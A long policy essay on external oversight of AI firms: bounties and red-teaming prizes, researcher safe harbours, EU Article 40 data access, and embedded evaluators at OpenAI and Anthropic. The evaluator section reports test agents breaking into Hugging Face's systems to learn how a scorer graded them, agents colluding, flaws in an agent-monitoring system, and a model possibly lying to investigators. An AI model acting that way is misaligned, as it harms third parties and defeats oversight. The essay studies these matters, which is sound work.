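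The team with the best ideas also didn't necessarily win. One finalist's system ran out of memory and stopped working, and another finalist lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a team could have finished in the top three by applying fairly standard techniques reliably. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had an interest in how people understand the result. But their conclusion isn't flattering to the winners, and it suggests that this kind of contest is better at producing dependable tools than new science.

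DARPA (2024) required teams to release their systems publicly to accept prizes, and four did so on the day of the final results. DARPA and its partner, a health research agency, added $1.4 million for putting the technology to use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, the program manager said teams would receive this money in stages as they showed that infrastructure organisations were adopting their tools. Tying payment to adoption is a good way to avoid paying for a prototype that nobody uses.

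### Who controls a bounty

Bounties work well for finding flaws because one working attack proves that a flaw exists. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan combined bounties and prizes in their Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored. The top five contestants each made 924 successful attacks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The 161 people who won money received about $1,070 each on average, so the challenge was a cheap way to find many flaws.

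Companies also run their own bounties, and they decide which flaws count. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays for attacks that make an AI agent leak a user's private information or do something harmful, but only if they work at least half the time. This rule saves OpenAI from investigating reports it can't reproduce, but it also excludes some serious flaws. If 100,000 agents encountered an attack that works 10 percent of the time, it would succeed about 10,000 times.

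OpenAI's public bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, though OpenAI handles some in private programmes. The company may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A researcher who found that ChatGPT encourages lonely people to depend on it might not qualify, because the harm builds up slowly and no single fix would prevent it.

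OpenAI's private programme for biological risks has offered larger rewards. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered only the version of GPT-5.5 in one desktop app. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI selects the participants, requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and has discretion over payments for partial success.

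OpenAI has good reason to keep secret the prompts that get past its safeguards, but it could safely publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long each fix took. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether an unclaimed reward means the safeguards held or only a few people tried to break them.

A public body could run its own bounty for flaws in AI products that anyone can use. It would decide which flaws count and publish them after giving companies a fixed period to repair them, as security researchers often do. Twenty rewards of $50,000 would cost $1 million. The researchers would still need legal protection.

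### Committing to buy a safety tool

A firm may hesitate to build a safety tool even if the government wants to buy it. Suppose the tool costs £5 million to develop and almost nothing to copy. Once the firm has spent the £5 million, the government can offer £100,000, and the firm may accept because it has no other customer. A firm that expects this won't build the tool. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how a purchase commitment can solve it.

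In an advance market commitment for a vaccine, donors put money in a fund that adds a fixed subsidy to the price of each dose that poorer countries buy, until the money runs out. Donors used a $1.5 billion version for a pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and two colleagues found that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready. The three economists disclose in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that they advised on the pneumococcal scheme, so they aren't neutral judges of the idea.

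A government could adapt this for the software that detects hijacked agents. It might set aside £10 million and pay £100 for each of the first 100,000 licences that hospitals and small businesses choose to buy, provided the software passes the secret tests. The advantage over a prize is that the supplier would earn nothing for a tool that does well in tests but is too awkward to use.

Paying for each copy makes less sense for software than for vaccines, though, because extra copies cost almost nothing and the public would benefit most if everyone had one. Another of Michael Kremer's ideas, the patent buyout, may fit better. In his 1998 proposal, companies bid for a patent at auction, which shows what it is worth to them. The government then buys it for more than that and usually lets everyone use the invention for free. Occasionally it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so companies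 have a reason to bid honestly.

If bidders valued the rights to the detector at £4 million, the government might pay £6 million and release the software to everyone. This method would work badly for a tool that mainly protects people who aren't its customers. Companies might bid almost nothing for software that detects sexual images made without a woman's consent, however much it was worth to her. The government would have to estimate that value itself, as it would for a prize.

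### Which gaps these payments can fill

Prizes work well for tools and benchmarks, and bounties for finding flaws in released products. Both can also address some ethical problems. A prize could produce a better test for discrimination in hiring software, for example, because judges could plant known biases in several models and see which entries find them.

Prizes are a poor choice for long observational studies. Few researchers could follow teenage chatbot users for ten years in the hope of being paid at the end. The organisers also could not specify the winning result without biasing the research, since a prize for proving that chatbots make teenagers lonelier would reward researchers for finding that they do. They could reward the best-designed study instead, but then they might as well give the team with the best design a grant at the start.

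Judges also can't settle an ethical disagreement by choosing a winner. In 2023, the funder now called Coefficient Giving ran an essay contest about the future of AI, with prizes of up to $50,000. Its *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists winning essays that argue, for example, that AI is very unlikely to become deceptive by default. A contest like this can bring out good arguments cheaply. But if the question were how much privacy people should give up for safer chatbots, the choice of winner would mostly reflect the judges' values.

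Contests that depend on private data need help from the company that holds it. The company could run the best entries on its users' conversations and release only the scores, much as Anthropic and DeepMind let the Inverse Scaling Prize test entries on their private models. But a prize paid to the contestants gives the company little reason to agree.

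## Legal protection and data access for outside researchers

OpenAI can close a researcher's account if its terms of use forbid the tests she ran, even if a prize rewards her for finding flaws in ChatGPT. The company could solve that problem by promising not to close accounts over such tests. If a flaw appears only in other people's conversations, she needs records that OpenAI keeps private, and a regulator would have to order the company to share them without exposing its users.

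### The risk of testing a released product

To find out whether a chatbot gives suicidal people dangerous advice, a researcher has to pose as a suicidal person and ask for it. Companies often forbid such requests because they can't easily tell researchers from people who mean harm.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules, and only Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI appeared to have an appeals process. Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI had all suspended people doing public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended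 his account without warning or explanation.

Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to break into someone's account. These protections generally didn't cover researchers who got a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets companies sue people who use their computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who break a digital lock on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

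It is hard to know how much research these fears have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on conversations among themselves and their colleagues, who had all gone ahead with such work, so their evidence leaves out people who were too worried to start. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But some researchers may have kept working and chosen safer subjects, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing.

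### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour for researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue a researcher who tests its product in good faith, and waives any terms of use that the test would break. Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes every reasonable effort not to suspend the researcher's account, and restores any account it suspends by mistake.

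In return for legal protection, the researcher tests only the systems the company has opened to testing, leaves other people's data alone, reports flaws promptly and keeps dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection covers research into any behaviour that the usage rules forbid, so it applies to work on discrimination as well as break-ins. The company can't have the final say on whether the researcher acted in good faith.

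A company can't protect researchers from criminal law. In some countries it is a crime to generate a sexual image of a child, even to check whether a model will do it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise testers, including AI companies and child-protection charities, to run these checks.

### What companies and lawmakers have done since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, although they thought the new wording was ambiguous. Companies still forbid most outside safety testing that they have not approved. OpenAI's December 2024 terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation.

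Companies also run researcher access programmes, which give approved applicants credits and sometimes extra permissions. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 of credits, enough for about ten small studies of flattery at the prices assumed earlier. Because companies choose the researchers, they can exclude their critics. Longpre and colleagues also reported that applicants might never hear back, and that people who knew OpenAI employees seemed to have an advantage.

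The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a safe harbour. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results under agreed conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. But the code focuses on large-scale dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it offers little protection to a student who uses her own account to study flattery by chatbots.

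In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions, refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that companies' terms and account suspensions were the main obstacle, and it doubted that the usual research methods broke digital locks. That doubt makes a lawsuit under section 1201 look less likely, but companies can still suspend researchers' accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

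A flaw in one company's model often exists in others, so a researcher may have to report it several times. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. A bill in Congress would have added AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities. A House committee approved it in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended.

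### Criminals who claim to be researchers

Someone who wants a recipe for poison could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what that person did, which a court could examine afterwards. If he never reported a flaw, or if he used the recipe, the company could still sue him and the police could still arrest him.

This works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, which are supposed to prevent harm. If an account asks 50 times how to make a nerve agent, the company has to decide whether to suspend it before knowing whether a paper will come out.

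Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or the US National AI Research Resource could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its users' data. Alternatively, AI companies could suspend suspicious accounts immediately and offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review.

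Appeals are enough for most research, since losing a week of work does little harm to a student studying AI flattery. Advance vetting makes more sense for weapons research, where a mistake could help someone kill people. Someone other than the company should choose which universities do the vetting, because the company could pick only friendly ones.

### Applying for private data under Article 40

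Even a researcher with full permission to test ChatGPT can't see how other people use it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out how to apply for non-public data, and researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

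Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a civil society group that does scientific research in the public interest. Tech Policy Press notes that universities anywhere in the world can apply. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such an interest isn't enough, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A team that relies on OpenAI credits might therefore have trouble getting OpenAI's data.

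The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list such risks, including illegal content, discrimination, harm to elections, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being. The applicant must explain why she needs the data and for how long, who is funding her, and how she will keep the data secure. She must also promise to publish her results where anyone can read them for free.

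Researchers can request any type of data that meets these conditions. The Commission's examples include records of what individual users saw, changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests. OpenAI ran an A/B test before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. Companies must publish catalogues of their data. Researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out, but they may struggle to describe records they have never seen. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that researchers worry that having to make very precise requests could keep them from finding unanticipated risks.

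The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on applications. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher in another EU country can apply through their national regulator, which initially assesses the application and forwards it to Ireland. The Irish regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the applicant why it won't. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.

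The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. The company can ask for mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the regulator. The Commission says that commercial concerns may justify safer ways of sharing the data, but not an automatic refusal.

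The regulator also decides how the researcher receives the data. The company may send her files or let her analyse the data in a secure system without taking a copy. It must supply the documentation she needs to understand the data, and it can't restrict her choice of software.

She may not share the data with other teams or with peer reviewers. That rule protects users but makes errors harder to catch. A second team that wanted to check her analysis would have to submit its own application and might wait another four months.

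Article 40 includes a separate right to publicly accessible data. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a university post, so journalists and campaigners may qualify if they meet the other conditions. The right covers public posts on a social network, but it is less useful for studying ChatGPT, where conversations are mostly private. It is unclear whether it covers ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own test questions. If it does, it could partly serve as a safe harbour for testing.

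### The record with social platforms

Before the Digital Services Act, researchers depended on platforms' goodwill. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts behind a New York University project on political advertising. In 2023 Ars Technica reported that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk would sue them.

The EU's Digital Services Act gave researchers rights to access platform data, but platforms were slow to respect them. The European Commission opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly because it suspected that they weren't giving researchers adequate access to public data. It reached a preliminary finding against X in July 2024. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October.

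In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The fine came 17 months after the preliminary finding and 18 months after the 2024 European elections, an obvious subject for such research. Laurence reports in *ChatGPT est un moteur de recherche aux yeux de l’Europe* that fines under the act total about €870 million. They include €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu. The total is a poor measure of how well researcher access works because the act covers many other duties.

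The right to private data is too new to have much of a track record. As an early example, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 120.4 million, from October 2025.

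OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will then have to answer requests from vetted researchers and assess its own risks. Missing the deadline brings no automatic penalty, as legal scholar Tobias Mast points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026). The Commission would have to act, and could fine OpenAI up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

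### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

People often use ChatGPT without searching the web, but its designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act may cover only search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report to that effect, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's EU user figures count only search. In Stan's example, a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

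Vermeulen and Lemoine think the act could be read more broadly. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one of these. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. But they also compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging, and that comparison could equally support the narrower reading.

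The Commission hasn't settled the question. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because ChatGPT can both converse and search the web. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable". Mast noted on 2 September that the decision was still unpublished. He considers the search engine label defensible because the act lets search engines present results in any format, but adds that lawmakers designed the act mainly for services that spread other people's content. In The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the designation uncharted territory.

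Designating ChatGPT a platform would have raised a different problem, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Stan argues that the label would imply that ChatGPT's answers are someone else's content.

The dispute matters for research on mental health, because people who confide in ChatGPT may never ask it to search. Even when they do, search and chat are hard to separate. If ChatGPT searches the web once in a conversation of 40 messages, a researcher may need all 40 to understand a dangerous reply near the end. The Commission would do better to state clearly that the chat function is a related system. Treating the whole conversation as part of the search service would also make sense, but it would leave out everyone who only chats.

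### A sample request about suicidal users

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A team of psychologists could use Article 40 to find out how serious this problem is. The core of their request might read:

> We request excerpts from conversations with adults in the EU between 1 March and 31 May 2027 in which OpenAI's systems detected signs of suicidal intent. We need 1,000 replies from early in conversations and 1,000 from after the hundredth message, each with the ten messages before it. Clinicians will rate how safe each reply is without knowing where it came from. We will work in a secure system and take out only totals.

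The psychologists have to explain why ordinary testing isn't enough. They could send ChatGPT invented messages from suicidal users, but this wouldn't show how often real users receive dangerous replies. A random sample of 2,000 weekly users would include only about three who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of about 0.15 percent. The psychologists therefore have to rely on OpenAI's detection system to find these conversations, and their study will leave out any that the system missed.

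The sample size also needs a justification. Suppose that 4 percent of early replies and 8 percent of late ones are unsafe. With 1,000 replies in each group, the difference would typically vary by about 1 percentage point by chance, so a 4-point gap would be convincing. With 100 in each group, it would vary by more than 3 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A regulator who cut the sample to 200 replies in total to protect privacy would still expose some users' private information, and the study probably wouldn't produce a useful answer.

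The psychologists might add several items to the core request. OpenAI could object to any of them if the designation doesn't cover ordinary chat, and it would object to most of them on other grounds as well.

| Item | OpenAI's likely objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts of flagged conversations, by length | It has never counted them this way | Access, if the underlying records exist |
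| The 2,000 excerpts | Users could be recognisable even without their names | Access in a secure system, perhaps to fewer excerpts |
| A/B tests of replies to distressed users | The results are trade secrets | Access in a secure system, since the Commission lists A/B tests as an example |
| Changes to the suicide safeguards | Details would help people get around them | Dates and general descriptions |
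| Training data and reward signals | These are trade secrets, and the study doesn't need them | Probable refusal |
| Whether users later harmed themselves | It doesn't have this information | Refusal |

If the psychologists applied on 1 June 2027 and OpenAI objected, they could wait until late October for a decision, and OpenAI might have replaced the model by then. The study could still show whether the problem had been serious, but too late to help the people who used that version.

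### American proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. The closest proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed research projects, and platforms would have had to provide data for those it approved. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the rules. Both versions expired without becoming law.

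Giving this job to the National Science Foundation has some appeal because it already reviews research proposals. But the senators wrote the bill for services on which people see other users' posts, so it probably wouldn't have covered ChatGPT. A new version could cover any AI service above a certain number of users, which would avoid the European argument over what counts as search. Until Congress passes a similar law, American academics can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU.

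### Privacy

Researchers have misused this kind of access before. In the 2010s the academic Aleksandr Kogan collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Conversations with a chatbot can be far more intimate than that data, and suicidal users haven't agreed to let a team of psychologists read theirs.

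European law gives health information special protection, so psychologists who request it would need a specific legal basis for using it and would have to assess the risks to users. The regulator can consult data protection authorities before it approves the request. Tech Policy Press raises concerns about researchers outside the EU, who may work under weaker privacy laws.

A secure system prevents someone from copying the conversations, but a clinician reading them could still recognise a neighbour. The psychologists could reduce the intrusion by starting with counts and asking for excerpts only if long conversations looked worse. They could also exclude conversations that mention unusual jobs or small towns, although this would make the sample less representative.

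Some intrusion is justified if the question is important enough and nothing less intrusive will answer it. Letting a few clinicians read 2,000 excerpts is reasonable if it could prevent suicides, but would be much harder to justify for a study of whether ChatGPT is too polite.

### Why user records don't explain training

Suppose the psychologists get their data and find that 8 percent of late replies are unsafe, compared with 4 percent of early ones. This could be because people who talk to ChatGPT for hours are more distressed and ask harder questions. Alternatively, the model's safety instructions may have less influence on its replies as the conversation grows. OpenAI may also have trained it mostly on short conversations or rewarded it for agreeing with the user.

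The psychologists could test the first explanation by comparing users who seemed equally distressed. They could test the second without private data, by sending ChatGPT the same worrying message at the start of a conversation and after 100 harmless ones. If the second answer was worse, the conversation's length would be part of the problem. But neither test would show whether OpenAI had used too few long conversations in training or rewarded agreement too heavily, because either mistake could produce the same replies.

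European regulators have more power than outside researchers to get information from OpenAI. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, they can require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. But if OpenAI never tried training the model on longer conversations, it may not know whether that would have made replies late in a conversation safer.

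## Placing evaluators and auditors inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can read its training records and ask its staff what they have tried. At OpenAI, for example, an evaluator with this access could learn a lot about why ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements with embedded evaluators.

When an evaluator or auditor works inside a company, the independence of her findings depends on the terms of her contract, such as who chose her, who pays her and which records she can open. It also matters whether staff can talk to her freely, who can cut passages from her report, and whether she can tell readers what the company kept from her.

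### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

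Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but not why. OpenAI's records included the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes while deciding what to do. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators concluded that the agents acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, and less to steal the answers.

The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. One said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many agents followed one another's requests, and someone who had only the transcripts might never have thought of it. But the investigators couldn't pursue the idea, because their agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

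The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right records. The company first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that discussed the attack without taking part. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a shared message board, including some the investigators already had.

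To test this larger set, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Other evaluators should copy this check, but it works only if the company provides a second set of records and hasn't altered both sets.

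Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, they would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years of working days to read. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

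Evaluators could avoid some of this problem by using another company's model, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. A good open model running on OpenAI's own machines would be a reasonable compromise.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack. METR had asked for more in a proposal the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

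OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, the private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, unless noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their decisions during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Their unusually candid admission is evidence that evaluators, like government institutes, feel pressure to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

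### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators had previously accepted much tighter control. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. That summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The two researchers found several and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times reported that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

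In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Reuters reported that when negotiating the details, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

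Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
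| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined ones, with no veto over findings | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
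| Disclosing limits | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it couldn't assess |

METR and Apollo have fairly similar rights to tell readers about redactions, but METR has much more freedom to decide what to investigate. With access to Anthropic's internal systems, its staff could find a problem that nobody had asked them to look for. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't encourage them to work against the company, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that they haven't attempted it in the company's own work, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

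OpenAI gave its other evaluators narrow assignments too. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

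Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what evaluators can examine. Transluce, for example, can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says its rules balance access against security and confidentiality.

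The companies have some reason for caution. An evaluator who moves to a rival could take secrets with her. METR's *Updates* also reports two security incidents at METR in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. These risks justify company-owned laptops and limits on copying files, but not letting OpenAI choose which employees an evaluator can interview, because an employee with something embarrassing to say is no more likely than others to leak a trade secret.

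Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but it does have one over those of some other evaluators. The company is creating three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the first level need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's claims about biological and chemical weapons.

Six people also can't read everything that a company with thousands of employees produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up. A small team can still find serious problems, but its silence on a subject doesn't mean there are none.

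None of these assignments covers discrimination or how chatbots affect the people who use them. METR couldn't easily use its placement at Anthropic to study lonely teenagers anyway, because customer data are off limits. So far, embedded evaluators are filling gaps in research on model misbehavior but adding almost nothing to ethics research.

### Who pays the evaluators

Even a well-funded evaluator needs the cooperation of the company it evaluates. METR doesn't take payment for assessing risks but accepts free access to models, according to its *Featured Research*. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. METR could have afforded the bill, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But OpenAI also provided help that wasn't for sale, switching off filters that were blocking the analysis and raising the investigators'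 usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, is more troubling. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, will lead the evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

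Suppose a consulting firm earns $5 million a year from assessing an AI company and $100 million from helping other businesses use that company's models. A harsh assessment could put the $100 million at risk. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict when it both audited Enron and consulted for it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

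Accenture can offer things a nonprofit can't, including enough staff to examine a large company. One solution is for Anthropic to hire Accenture for internal checks, which any sensible company needs, and stop calling the results independent. Another is for a pooled fund to choose and pay the evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

An evaluator can have a financial interest in a company that pays it no fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Rejecting the offer is a sign of independence, but founders of an evaluation company who might one day accept such an offer have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

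### What employees can tell an evaluator

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from employee interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could ask for the scoring records and publish if they supported the engineer's account. If the records no longer existed, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could confirm the account or refuse. If it refused, readers would learn only that Apollo had asked about something and received no answer.

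There is a decent argument for the rule. Employees can misremember, or repeat gossip about a project they didn't work on. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for its accuracy, unlike an anonymous remark. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what somebody said, and since OpenAI chooses whom Apollo meets, it could often guess who said it. Engineers who realize this may say nothing.

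The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a proposal asking AI companies to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would protect an engineer better than Apollo's rule does, provided the evaluator could use what the engineer said without giving details that identified her.

This problem became more serious around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes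 he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

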